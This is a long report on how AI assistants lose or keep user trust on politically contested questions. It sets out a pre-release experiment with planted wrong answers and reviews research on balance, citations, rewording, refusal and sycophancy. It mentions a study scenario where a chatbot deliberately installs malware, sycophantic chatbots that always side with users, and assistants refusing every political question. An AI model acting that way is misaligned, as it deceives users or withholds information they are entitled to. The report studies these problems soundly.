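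These studies matter especially for distrustful audiences, because the gap between algorithms and people grew with participants' discomfort with new technology. It was clear only among those who scored above about 3.2 out of 5 on discomfort. Spillover also affected what people said they would do. Parents who had read about an algorithm's failure were less willing to apply for family benefits handled by another algorithm than parents who had read about a person's failure. The difference was about one point on a seven-point scale.

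Longoni and colleagues measured how much more people generalized from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, not how much they generalized in total. Every group they compared read about a failure, so some participants may have expected algorithms to do badly anyway. In these failures, people also lost money or care they were entitled to, which is far more serious than a wrong number in a chat.

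*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) compared a harmful act with a harmless one. Its 727 participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version the assistant deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind with its work, and in the other it installed ordinary software. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of its kind in general, were to behave immorally.

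The sabotage raised this rating by 1.90 points out of 7 for the chatbot and by 1.19 for chatbot assistants in general, so about 63% of the effect spread to the group. For human assistants, the rating rose by 2.63 for the individual and 0.82 for the group, so about 31% spread. When Manoli and colleagues compared the two groups directly, they found that the difference between 1.19 and 0.82 could be due to chance.

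The difference was clearer in a second experiment with 684 people, where the assistant was named Ezal and the groups were "AIs" and "humans" in general. One AI's misconduct still made people think worse of all AIs, but one human's did not affect their opinion of humanity. The researchers measured moral judgements rather than trust, and the misconduct was deliberate sabotage in an imagined office. The result is therefore relevant to users who think a political error was deliberate, while those who see it as a mistake may generalise less.

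Some users of an honest assistant will arrive with doubts they formed because of another company's product, and their first ratings will reflect that product's errors as well as the assistant's own. A convincing explanation of how the assistant differs from other systems may protect it, as it did for the algorithms in the benefits experiment, though nobody in that experiment had a political reason to disbelieve the explanation.

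Whether the loss of trust reaches the organisation behind an AI probably depends on how users explain the error. Kox and colleagues point out that a machine's choices reflect the priorities of the people who programmed it, so a person who objects to those choices may also come to distrust the developers. Manoli and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed a service robot's mistakes more on the firm that deployed it than on the robot. But Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people judged a brand less harshly when an algorithm had caused harm than when a person had. None of this research concerned political answers. If the same reasoning applies, a user who blames a wrong ballot figure on a glitch may lose trust only in the assistant, while one who thinks the answer was deliberately slanted has a reason to distrust the company and everything else it makes.

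## Testing the effect in an audience before release

Researchers do not seem to have compared how much trust an AI loses when it makes the same error on a political and a neutral subject, but an operator can make that comparison with the people who will use the assistant. The operator needs a copy of the assistant that gives scripted answers to a few key questions, and many participants, because the test measures the difference between two losses of trust.

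### Choosing and matching the questions

The test needs pairs of questions that are equally difficult and consequential, with identity at stake in only one question of each pair. The number of parcels that the county's post office returned to senders might be a better match for the ballot count than a film date, since a wrong film date hardly matters to anyone. Both answers are single figures about local administration, and the scripted wrong answers can be off by the same proportion.

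Few people know either figure, so participants could first read a fact sheet that includes both. The wrong political answer should go against the participants' side, because they may overlook or forgive an error that favours it. The operator therefore has to ask participants beforehand which party they support and write a version of each error for each side.

The operator runs a pilot to check whether the questions match. People from the same audience read the fact sheet, answer each question, and say how sure they are, how much harm a wrong answer could do, and how much the subject matters to a group they belong to. Then they see the scripted wrong answer and say whether they think it is right. The operator keeps the pairs that differ on identity and match on everything else. Confidence needs the closest match, because users who are more sure of their answers lose more trust when a source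 contradicts them, whatever the subject.

A small pilot can easily miss a mismatch. If 50 different people rate each question, the 95% interval around the difference between two questions is about ±0.4 standard deviations, twice the effect the main test is designed to detect. With 400 ratings per question, the interval is ±0.14, and each person can rate several questions.

A dozen pairs would be much better than one. With a single pair, the result could come from something peculiar about parcels, and adding participants would only measure that peculiarity more precisely.

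### Assigning people to five groups

The operator assigns each participant at random to one of five groups.

| Question | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Correct, and people accept it |
| Neutral | Wrong |
| Identity-laden | Correct, and people accept it |
| Identity-laden | Wrong |
| Identity-laden | Correct, but most people in the pilot disbelieved it |

The four groups with accepted or wrong answers form a factorial design, which pairs each kind of question with each kind of answer. The group given the disbelieved truth shows how much trust the assistant loses by being honest. To learn whether politics adds to that loss, the operator would need another group given a neutral truth that people disbelieve, such as the fact that toilets do not flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

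A session could run as follows:

1. The participant asks the assistant four neutral questions and gets correct answers.
2. She rates her trust in it.
3. She asks the key question and gets the answer chosen for her group.
4. She rates her trust again.
5. She answers six questions on unrelated subjects, sees the assistant's correct answer to each, and may change her own.
6. She says whether she thought the answer to the key question was right.
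7. She reads an explanation of the experiment.

The participant can then use the assistant freely for four weeks. The operator records whether she returns to it during that time, then sends her a final survey. How often she changes her answers in step 5 measures her reliance on the assistant, which can change independently of the trust she reports.

### Separate scales for performance and moral trust

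A single trust question would mix doubts about the assistant's accuracy with doubts about its honesty. Malle and Ullman's 2023 paper, *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describes a questionnaire that separates them. Its performance scale covers how reliable and competent a machine or person seems, and its moral scale covers how ethical, transparent and benevolent they seem. The full version has 20 short items, and a 10-item version suits studies that ask for ratings more than once.

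People can also answer "Does Not Fit" if they find it absurd to rate, for example, a machine's ethics. These answers are left out of the moral averages, so if people give them more often after a political error, the averages will come from different kinds of people in different groups. The operator should therefore report how many people chose "Does Not Fit" in each group.

In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested an earlier version of the measure on 759 people. Participants read about a robot in a job such as airport security, rated it, and then learned that its behaviour had changed for better or worse. One airport robot, for example, began to disregard procedures when choosing travellers to search. Ratings of reliability and capability moved together, as did those of ethics and sincerity, which supports using one score for each pair.

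Whether the robot had improved or got worse explained about 40% of the variation in how performance ratings changed, but only 17% for moral ratings. The moral scale may be less sensitive, so a smaller fall on it does not show that people doubted the assistant's honesty less than its accuracy. Comparing the groups on one scale at a time is safer. Malle and Ullman also acknowledge that the scales overlap, with correlations between their parts often above 0.5.

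### Calculating the extra loss

Suppose the ratings of moral trust, from 0 to 7, have these averages:

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Identity-laden | 5.0 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

The quantity of interest is a difference of differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

extra loss = (5.0 − 4.2) − (5.2 − 4.7) = 0.3 points

Comparing only the wrong answers would give an estimate of 0.5 points, which is too high because people also trusted the assistant 0.2 points less when it answered a political question correctly.

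If the group that received a true answer but didn't believe it gave an average rating of 4.3, the answer lowered the rating by 0.7 points, almost as much as a real error. Making the assistant more accurate would then do little to help the operator. An extra loss of only 0.1 points on the performance scale would fit the idea that users see the political error as bias.

The operator should decide before the test which measure will determine the result, because when there are four measures (two scales, a measure of reliance and a return rate), one may well show a difference by chance.

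### How many people the test needs

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, an extra loss of 0.3 points is 0.2 standard deviations. The statistics blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the standard errors for an experiment with N people in equal groups, where σ is the standard deviation:

difference between two groups: 2σ ÷ √N

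difference of differences: 4σ ÷ √N

For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors. For an effect of 0.2 standard deviations:

simple difference: N = (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.2)² = 784, or 392 people in each of two groups

difference of differences: N = (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.2)² = 3,136, or 784 people in each of four groups

The group with the disbelieved truth takes part only in a simple comparison, so it needs only 392 people, which brings the total to 3,528. Experiments of nearly this size are practical. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paid 2,800 people $12 an hour to talk with a chatbot for *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. At that rate, twenty-minute sessions for 3,528 people would cost about $14,000, plus the recruitment platform's fees.

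A much smaller test could show that errors lower trust, but it would probably miss the extra loss when the error is about politics. In the invented example, an error lowers trust by 0.65 points on average across the two subjects, and about 170 people would be enough to detect that. With 784 people in the four main groups, the chance of detecting the extra loss would be only 29%. If the test did detect it, the estimate would be about 85% too large on average, because only unusually large estimates would reach significance. Such weak tests are common. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found that the median chance of detecting an interaction of typical size was 18%.

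In a small test, it is also easy to conclude that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, a mistake the research-methods blog Data Colada warns about. With 50 people in each group, the political loss of 0.8 points would be significant and the neutral loss of 0.5 would not. But the 95% interval for the extra loss from political errors would run from about −0.5 to 1.1 points, which includes zero, so an operator could not conclude that only political errors matter.

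The rating before the key question makes the test more precise, because the operator can adjust for how much each person trusted the assistant at the start. If ratings before and after correlated at 0.7, the main groups would need about 1,600 people instead of 3,136. However, people may try to stay consistent with their first rating. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 people and found slightly smaller effects when people had answered the same question beforehand. They still recommend asking twice in most cases, because the gain in precision usually outweighs this bias.

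Other ways to reduce the number of participants suit this test less well. Giving each participant both a neutral and a political error would require far fewer people, but trust lost over one error could carry over to the next. A one-tailed test, which checks only for a larger loss on politics, would also require fewer people, but it could not detect a smaller loss. In the voice assistant experiments, people often minded an offensive joke less than a failed command.

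The sample size depends heavily on how small an effect the operator wants to detect. Detecting an extra loss of 0.4 standard deviations takes 784 people in total. Detecting a loss of 0.08, which would result if one user in ten decided the assistant was on the other side, takes 19,600. Testing whether the extra loss differs by 0.2 between sceptics and everyone else takes 12,544, even with equal numbers of each. An operator whose audience is sceptical should therefore recruit only from that audience.

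### Sceptics who never join

People who are sceptical of AI are hard to recruit. Members of paid online panels have chosen to answer surveys, and those who accept a study about a chatbot have also agreed to use one. People who want nothing to do with AI will mostly be missing. Weighting the sample by party, age and education can't correct this, because the Republicans in the panel may trust AI more than the Republicans outside it.

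This could bias the result in either direction. People who start with little trust have less of it to lose, so the panel may exaggerate the loss. But they may also be more likely to see a wrong number as a lie, so the panel may instead understate the loss.

Panels that choose members by random sampling are a better starting point than opt-in panels. Jordan and colleagues note that their members tend to be more attentive and have less practice at taking surveys. Operators can also recruit through churches, unions, local radio or other organisations the audience trusts. The invitation could describe a study of information services, and the consent page could then mention the AI before anyone agrees to take part. The number of people who leave at that page gives a rough idea of how many the test is missing.

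### Errors that people miss and truths they reject

If people notice political errors more often than neutral ones, the test can show an extra loss of trust from political errors that does not exist. Suppose everyone who notices an error loses one point of trust, whatever the subject. If 60% notice the neutral error and 90% notice the political one, the average losses will be 0.6 and 0.9 points, and the political error will appear to reduce trust by an extra 0.3 points. Leaving out the people who missed the error would not solve this, because those who notice a neutral error may be unusually careful or suspicious. The operator has to make sure in the pilot that people notice both errors equally often.

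Errors that everyone notices are easy to write but may be too absurd for a pre-release test. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested trust questionnaires with a video in which a chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. Such answers are useful for checking whether errors change questionnaire scores at all, but in a pre-release test they would make the assistant look broken rather than mistaken or biased.

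Asking people to look for faults is a poor substitute for planting them. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, asked 254 people in the United States to test whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. They chose what to ask, held 551 conversations and flagged any problems they saw. Many failed to find the problems they had expected. Participants, on average, rated the chatbot as more trustworthy afterwards, whether or not they had found anything wrong, and trust could rise quickly even among initial sceptics. Those who had trusted it more at the start flagged fewer problems.

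Many participants used the session to test the chatbot for themselves, according to the University of Maryland's *Rethinking the “Charisma Trap” in Human-AI Interaction*. If it handled their trick questions, they assumed it was reliable. They looked for obvious faults such as political favouritism. A professional tone, quick replies or the mere presence of citations could reassure them. Tolsdorf and colleagues think people also tended to see the answers as deliberate and reasoned.

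The rise compares trust before and after, so it may have come as much from using a helpful chatbot as from probing it. Either way, trust may also rise during an operator's test, even in the groups that get a wrong answer. If it rose by 0.6 points after correct answers and 0.1 after wrong ones, the error would have left trust half a point lower than a correct answer would have, even though average trust rose in both groups. An operator without a correct-answer group would see only the 0.1-point rise and conclude that the error was harmless.

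Correct answers cause a different problem if some people reject them. Suppose 30% of the group given the accepted political truth disbelieve it, and each trusts the assistant 0.8 points less. The group's average trust falls by 0.24 points, and the measured extra loss from politics shrinks from 0.3 points to 0.06. The operator would see almost no effect of politics, because both political groups contain people who think the assistant was wrong. To prevent this, the operator should use only truths that nearly everyone in the pilot accepted, and put the disputed ones in the fifth group.

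Participants should complete the trust and reliance measures before judging whether the key answer was right, because checking an AI's work can change how much people trust it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had people review an AI that located objects in images. Those who corrected its mistakes by adjusting the boxes it had drawn trusted it less than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. The researchers found no such effect when people adjusted the words an AI used to identify a text's topic, which is more a matter of opinion. If participants see neutral questions as more factual than political ones, correcting answers could lower trust more in the neutral groups and hide any extra loss of trust caused by political questions.

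### Changed ratings and missing users

People may rate an AI lower without changing what they do with its answers. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered moral trust by 0.18 standard deviations, performance trust by 0.11 and people's stated likelihood of using the chatbot again by 0.15. But it did not measurably change how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A small change is still possible, since the 95% interval for how right people felt included reductions of up to 0.19.

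Users with a low opinion of the assistant may also keep using it if they have no convenient alternative. The operator could let participants choose between the assistant and a search engine for some of the unrelated questions. This would show which source they consult as well as which one they believe.

A lasting loss of trust can look like a recovery if the people who lost trust quit. Suppose that after a political error, seven users in ten rate the assistant 5 and three rate it 2, for an average of 4.1. If those three never return, the average in the final survey will be 5.0 even though nobody has changed their mind. The operator should count everyone who began the test when calculating the return rate, and compare the first ratings from people who left with the first ratings from people who stayed. The operator should pay people for the final survey whether or not they used the assistant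 again.

Follow-up surveys can lose most of a sample within a week. Greene and Murphy (*Debriefing works*, 2023) contacted people who had completed a study of fake COVID-19 stories. Of the 4,228 participants, 2,282 had given a valid email address and 1,738 (41% of all participants) completed the follow-up. At that rate, an operator would need to start with about 1,900 people in each main group to have 784 left. These participants had come from an article on a news website, and a paid panel might keep more of its members.

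### Debriefing people who saw falsehoods

Participants who were given a wrong answer have to learn the truth before they leave, and a short notice may not be enough on political subjects. In *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier experiment on false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The claims raised vaccine hesitancy by 14.3 percentage points. Among people who then read a standard debriefing, hesitancy was still 8.4 points higher than among those who had seen no false claims. Standard debriefings worked more consistently for non-political myths, so an operator who used one in this test might leave participants misinformed only on the political questions.

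Clayton and colleagues then tested a stronger debriefing. Immediately after the main questions, participants read a detailed fact-check, then had to tick a box affirming that they had seen false information for the purpose of research. A sentence next to the box stated the truth. This debriefing improved the accuracy of their beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while a standard one had no discernible effect. Some people may have ticked the box without changing their minds, and the researchers did not test whether the improvement lasted.

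Greene and Murphy give some reason to expect that the effect of a debriefing can last. A week after a detailed debriefing, their participants believed the fake stories less than before, and the stories' small effects on their plans for their health had disappeared. Everyone was debriefed for ethical reasons, so there was no comparison group, and part of the improvement may have been ordinary forgetting. Participants had also become less likely to believe fake stories they had not seen before.

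A thorough debriefing makes the four-week follow-up harder to interpret, because people who learn that researchers planted the error may forgive the assistant. The follow-up then measures only the remaining loss of trust, which is probably smaller than an ordinary user's. If an ethics committee agreed, an operator could correct the error at once and wait four weeks to reveal that it was planted, but Clayton and colleagues did not test this split debriefing. For political falsehoods, it seems better to explain everything at once and accept a less informative follow-up.

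People who were given a true answer they disbelieved need to be told that it was correct and shown the evidence. Otherwise, a general notice that some answers were false could confirm their mistake. The debriefing should also appear when someone closes the session early, since the people most annoyed by a wrong answer may be the first to leave. The operator can limit harm by planting errors only about past events, never about how to vote or whether a medicine is safe.

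## Answering contested questions honestly for people who distrust the source

If a test before release shows that an assistant loses trust by giving true answers, the operator can still choose whom the assistant cites, how it words an unwelcome truth and whether it answers at all. Some of these choices increase trust but reduce accuracy.

### Who distrusts AI answers and why

In March 2026, 76% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, while 21% said most or almost all of the time. Trust may be even lower on politics. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,954 people in which 12% trusted political information from chatbots most of the time or just about always, and more than half almost never trusted it.

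Party affects trust in chatbots much less than it affects trust in the news. More than half of Democrats and about a quarter of Republicans in Shin's survey trusted traditional media, but only about one in ten people in either party trusted chatbots. Age mattered more than party, as 17% of people under 30 trusted chatbots on politics, compared with 6% of people aged 65 and over. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that Republicans viewed AI more favourably than Americans overall. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that its distrustful users are mostly on the right.

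The polls show how many people distrust AI more clearly than they show why. Some people doubt its accuracy. In a survey by the polling centre AP-NORC (2026), 49% were not confident that information from chatbots or AI search results was reliable and factual. In The Center Square's *Poll* (2026), 57% of voters had little or no trust in AI to provide accurate and unbiased information, though that question doesn't separate errors from bias. Others distrust the companies that make AI. The Next Web (2026) describes polling in which 59% had little or no confidence that US companies could develop AI responsibly. Better answers might reduce worries about accuracy and bias, but they can't do much to reassure someone who objects to the company.

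Many people who distrust AI assistants may never ask one about politics. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections in October 2026, although about half use chatbots for something. People who do ask probably trust the answers more than the public as a whole does.

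### Settled facts, disputed facts and values

How to answer honestly depends on whether the question is about a settled fact, a disputed fact or a value. A factual question is settled when the evidence is so strong that more is unlikely to change the answer, however many people reject it. It is disputed when the evidence is thin or conflicting and competent researchers disagree. A value question is about what people want or think is right, so evidence alone can't answer it.

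| Kind of question | Example | Honest answer | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Who won the 2020 US presidential election? | States the fact and the evidence for it | Treats denial as an equally good view |
| Disputed fact | Do executions deter murder? | Explains what the evidence can and can't show | Picks a side and sounds certain |
| Value question | Should the United States abolish the death penalty? | Sets out the main views fairly | Presents one set of values as neutral |

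One question can combine a settled fact, an unresolved empirical question and a value judgment. Someone who asks about abolishing the death penalty may want to know whether American courts have sentenced innocent people to death (they have), whether executions deter murder, and whether a state should ever kill. An answer that treats all three the same way misleads her, either by presenting the wrongful convictions as opinion or by presenting somebody's values as fact.

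The political scientist Andrew Hall makes a similar distinction in the essay *AI's Political Architecture*. When evidence is mixed or values compete, Hall wants models to explain the trade-offs and describe each view so well that its own supporters would accept the description. When the evidence is overwhelming, Hall wants them to state the conclusion. Google's Gemini failed to do this in February 2024, when someone asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk tweeting memes had harmed society more. It answered that this was for each individual to decide.

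The operator has to decide which facts are settled, and a distrustful user may suspect it of favouring one party. Hall admits that this decision is very hard and recommends that developers publish when a model stays neutral, when it asserts a conclusion and how it handles uncertainty. Sceptics could then at least check whether the operator applies the same standard to facts that embarrass each side.

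### Stating a fact that the user rejects

Stating the answer plainly keeps it accurate and can change minds even among doubters. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* with 5,432 registered voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. At the start, Republicans rated their agreement with false election rumours at about 7.0 on average on a scale from 0 to 10, and Democrats at about 2.5.

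Most participants had a scripted conversation with a chatbot, and about one in nine read an AI-written article instead. In the treatment group, the chatbot or article explained what was wrong with rumours about either non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. The control group got material on another topic, such as how to make a plan for voting. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims and rated how far they agreed with them.

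The explanations lowered agreement with the rumours by 0.32 points, and the difference was 0.20 points at a follow-up after the election. Agreement with rumours on the topic that participants had not discussed also fell, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 at the follow-up, so people seem to have learned something more general than a rebuttal of two stories. The changes are still small. A Republican who started at 7.0 and moved by the average amount would end at about 6.7 and still mostly believe the rumour.

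Confidence in the national vote count was harder to change for long. The explanations raised it by 0.16 points overall and by 0.25 among Republicans, but the effect was no longer detectable after the election. By then, Trump's victory had raised Republicans' confidence relative to other voters' by about a point, several times as much as the explanations had.

Linegar and colleagues measured beliefs about elections but not trust in the chatbot, so participants may have accepted part of the explanation and still trusted the chatbot less afterwards, as ordinary updating predicts. The article countered the rumours about as well as the chatbot did, but so few people read it that the study could have missed a modest difference. An operator might therefore get much of the benefit from a well-written page that the assistant can link to.

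Less scripted conversations may have larger effects. Linegar and colleagues cite experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which talking with an AI chatbot produced sizeable and lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories. Linegar and colleagues expected smaller effects in their own study because they limited the chatbot to factual material about elections and ran the study during a heated campaign. But a persuasive chatbot isn't necessarily an honest one, since the always-wrong assistant that Jones and colleagues tested also changed people's minds.

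### Setting out several views

On value questions, people in both parties seem to want balance. Hall and fellow political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer had 10,007 Americans compare answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics that mostly involve trade-offs between values. Participants made 180,126 judgments and saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. Even Democrats saw a leftward slant in three of the five major models that *AI's Political Architecture* compares.

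Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers much higher in quality. When the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and people saw them as more neutral. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models in future. This is encouraging for an operator with a sceptical audience on the right, but the evidence is about value questions, and an ambivalent answer to a factual question such as who won an election would be false.

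Some people may also call an answer unslanted because they agree with it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments with 3,285 people, who considered chatbots that agreed with them unbiased and chatbots that challenged them highly biased. Agreement can't fully explain the preference for neutral answers, since Democrats noticed a slant towards their own side, but its effect does mean that an operator shouldn't rely on a user's judgment of whether an answer is balanced.

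*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment in which 83 people discussed whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. It compared a chatbot that gave an argument on each side of every point with one that always agreed with the participant and one that always disagreed.

| Chatbot | Trust, from 1 to 7 | Participants who changed their opinion |
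|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% |
| Agreeing | 5.17 | 33% |
| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% |

The opposing chatbot scored 0.93 points below the balanced one, a very large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. The gap between the balanced and agreeing chatbots was small enough to be due to chance. So on this topic, a chatbot didn't have to agree with people to earn their trust.

The opposing chatbot earned the least trust but changed the most minds, with 59% of participants changing their stated opinion after talking with it. About a third of participants changed theirs after talking with a chatbot that agreed with them, so opposition itself probably changed the opinions of a little over a quarter. An operator who cares only about trust would still choose a balanced chatbot, but one who wants people to reconsider a mistaken belief might choose an opposing one.

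Several features of the experiment limit what it implies for an honest assistant. The trust measure was based partly on whether the advice seemed objective and free of a hidden agenda, which almost guarantees a high score for a chatbot that always argues both sides. The topic had no right answer, and Song and colleagues doubt that it was part of many participants' identity. The opposing chatbot contradicted everyone, whatever they said. Some participants noticed that it switched sides when they did, and one thought this made it unreliable. An honest assistant would disagree only when the evidence required it and would keep to its position.

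Participants trusted the opposing chatbot least, even though its replies began by acknowledging their arguments with words such as "I understand, but I disagree".

### False balance on climate change

Balance is misleading when one of the views is false, but it can still be attractive, as a climate news chatbot called Infobot shows. Dolan (2026) reports in *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* that Infobot offered users eight headlines. Four reflected mainstream science in support of climate action, and four argued against action or called climate change a hoax. Users chose which summaries to read and then rated the chatbot.

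In the first study, 84 people with strong general conspiracy beliefs trusted Infobot more than 93 people with weak ones. But the two groups hardly differed in whether they believed humans cause global warming, so the researchers ran a second study with 58 people chosen for their beliefs about climate change. Again, the 23 who believed in climate conspiracies trusted the chatbot more.

The researchers suspect that believers appreciated seeing their views on an equal footing with mainstream science. The studies can't confirm this, because nobody used a version of Infobot that presented only the science. Believers might simply have liked getting news from a machine instead of a journalist. A direct test would give some of them an even mix of headlines and others a mix that reflected the evidence.

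People with conspiracy beliefs read the mainstream side less carefully even when they trusted the chatbot. In the first study, they opened about as many mainstream summaries as the other group did but spent less time on them than on the alternative ones.

Shreya Dubey, who led the research, warned that the even mix "risks creating a false equivalence". That seems right in this case, because a reader who took the headlines as a guide to scientific opinion would wrongly conclude that scientists were evenly divided. The believers' trust is therefore a poor reason to use this kind of balance on settled facts.

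An honest assistant could still explain what people who reject mainstream climate science believe and why, then say which of their claims are wrong and which raise a fair question. For example, someone may reject the science because she fears what climate policy will do to her job. How to share the cost of cutting emissions is partly a question of values, and the assistant can set out several answers without pretending that the warming is in doubt.

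### Citing sources the audience accepts

A user who distrusts the assistant may believe it if it cites someone she trusts. Official sources may not help, because trust in them is low and changes with the party in power. AP-NORC found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72% to 41%. On vaccines, Fortune (2026) reports that about six in ten people in each party trust the federal government only a little or not at all.

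Election results have the same problem. About a third of adults told AP-NORC that they had little or no trust in government certifications for accurate information about the midterm results. A link to the certified result may not make an answer any more credible to them.

A source on the user's own side could be much more persuasive, because it had a reason to report something else. Suppose the user in the ballot example thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant is right that officials rejected 2,100 ballots. The assistant could cite a newspaper that favours the winning party, or a report by her own party's election observers. The chances below are invented.

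| Source | Chance of reporting 2,100 if it is true | Chance of reporting 2,100 if it is false | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper on the other side | 90% | 60% | 7% |
| Her own party's observers | 60% | 2% | 61% |

For the observers, the calculation is:

belief afterwards = (0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.030 ÷ 0.049 ≈ 61%

The observers are less likely than the newspaper to report the figure, even if it is true. But their report is far more convincing, because they would rarely make up a number that hurts their own side.

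She might also conclude that the observers had betrayed the party. The chatbots that Kim and colleagues tested lost trust when they departed from their party's usual position, and people may react to human sources the same way. An operator could test this by showing one group the answer with the observers' report and another group the same answer with the official report.

Sources chosen for their appeal may not support the answer. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes tests of Truth Search, a chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social. The chatbot cited only a handful of conservative outlets, often on barely related subjects, so the citations made its answers look conservative without supporting them. Its answers to two political quizzes still placed it on the left.

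Citing sources the user already trusts might well increase her trust in the answer, since some users take the mere presence of citations as a sign of reliability. The operator therefore has reason to check that each cited page contains the claim, and that the assistant would have given the same answer even if it had found no source the user trusts. If the best evidence comes from an agency she distrusts, the assistant should cite that evidence anyway and add a source she accepts if there is one.

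### Removing loaded wording

Replacing charged words may do nothing to make an answer more acceptable. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, took ten opinion headlines from the liberal news channel MSNBC that conservatives had found especially untrustworthy. In one experiment, an AI model rewrote them by swapping individual words for milder ones. In another, the model could reframe the whole headline in a style closer to conservative writing. Readers rated how trustworthy each headline was from 1 to 7. Separate groups of conservatives compared the old and new versions.

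| Type of rewriting | Change in conservatives' trust | Comparisons in which raters thought a factual claim had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping words | +0.05, which could be due to chance | 24.0% |
| Reframing | +0.37 | 38.1% |

Reframing also raised liberals' trust, by 0.16 points, so it didn't alienate the channel's usual audience. The gain was larger among readers who distrusted the media (0.36 points) than among those who trusted it (0.17).

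One of the changes suggests that the extra trust may have come from making a weaker claim. The original headline, "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate", became "Trump's recent stance on the Civil Rights Act viewed as permitting discrimination". The new version states only that somebody thinks the policy permits discrimination, not that it does.

Presenting a claim as a view may be fair when it comes from an opinion column, but it would distort a settled fact. An assistant that said "Joe Biden is viewed as having won the 2020 election" might please some users, but it would leave them worse informed. An operator can safely remove insults and sarcasm from an answer, but after any deeper rewriting should check the claims against the original.

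AI models poorly predicted whether the rewriting would work. Feroz and Kunst gave the same headlines to six models and told each to respond as particular conservative readers would. All six predicted that swapping words would raise trust, and the model that had written the new versions predicted a rise of 0.27 points, but real readers hardly reacted. An operator that tests its answers only on simulated users could spend a lot of effort on changes that real users hardly notice.

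### Declining to answer

An assistant can avoid contradicting anyone by refusing to discuss politics. In Brookings' tests in late 2025, Gemini refused every question on two political quizzes, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the version before it. Most of the other chatbots answered after one or two reminders to choose one of the listed options.

The quizzes asked chatbots for their own preferences, which an assistant can honestly decline to give. It has no vote, and users may reasonably not want its opinion on abortion. Refusing to state a fact, such as how many ballots officials rejected, is different because the user who asked keeps whatever figure she already believed.

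Refusing to answer can also lose trust that answering would not have put at risk. In the earlier example, a user asked 100 election questions, and ten accurate answers contradicted something she was sure of. An assistant that refused all 100 questions to avoid those ten would also withhold the other ninety answers, which might have helped her or raised her opinion of it.

The worst pattern may be refusing at first and then answering when pressed, because a suspicious user could take that as proof that the assistant had been hiding its view. Refusing questions about one party more often than the other would look just as bad, and an operator can check for this by asking each question twice with the parties' names swapped. A short, consistent rule, such as always giving facts and never giving preferences, would be easier to defend.

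### Agreeing with the user

People reliably trust an AI more when it agrees with them, even when they are wrong. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people on conflicts in personal relationships. Some participants read an AI's response to an invented dilemma, and others discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI in a live chat. The AI either took the user's side or did not.

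In both experiments, people rated the agreeable responses about 9% higher for quality. They also trusted the agreeable AI more and were more willing to use it again. After the live chat, those who had talked with the agreeable AI rated themselves as more in the right, by about one point out of seven, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

In the three experiments on political topics, people also preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them, and brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made their views more extreme and more certain. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports that a one-sided choice of facts made people more extreme, while validation made the conversations enjoyable.

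An assistant might therefore keep some of the enjoyment without slanting the facts. It could tell the user that it is reasonable to ask why officials rejected so many ballots, then give her a complete answer. This is a hopeful reading, since the polite opposing chatbot in the experiment by Song and colleagues still lost trust. Cheng and colleagues point out that an AI can also be sycophantic by approving of a person while rejecting what she says. The assistant can honestly acknowledge that the user's question is fair, but it would be making a false statement if it told her that unjustified suspicions were justified.

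### Company tests and government rules

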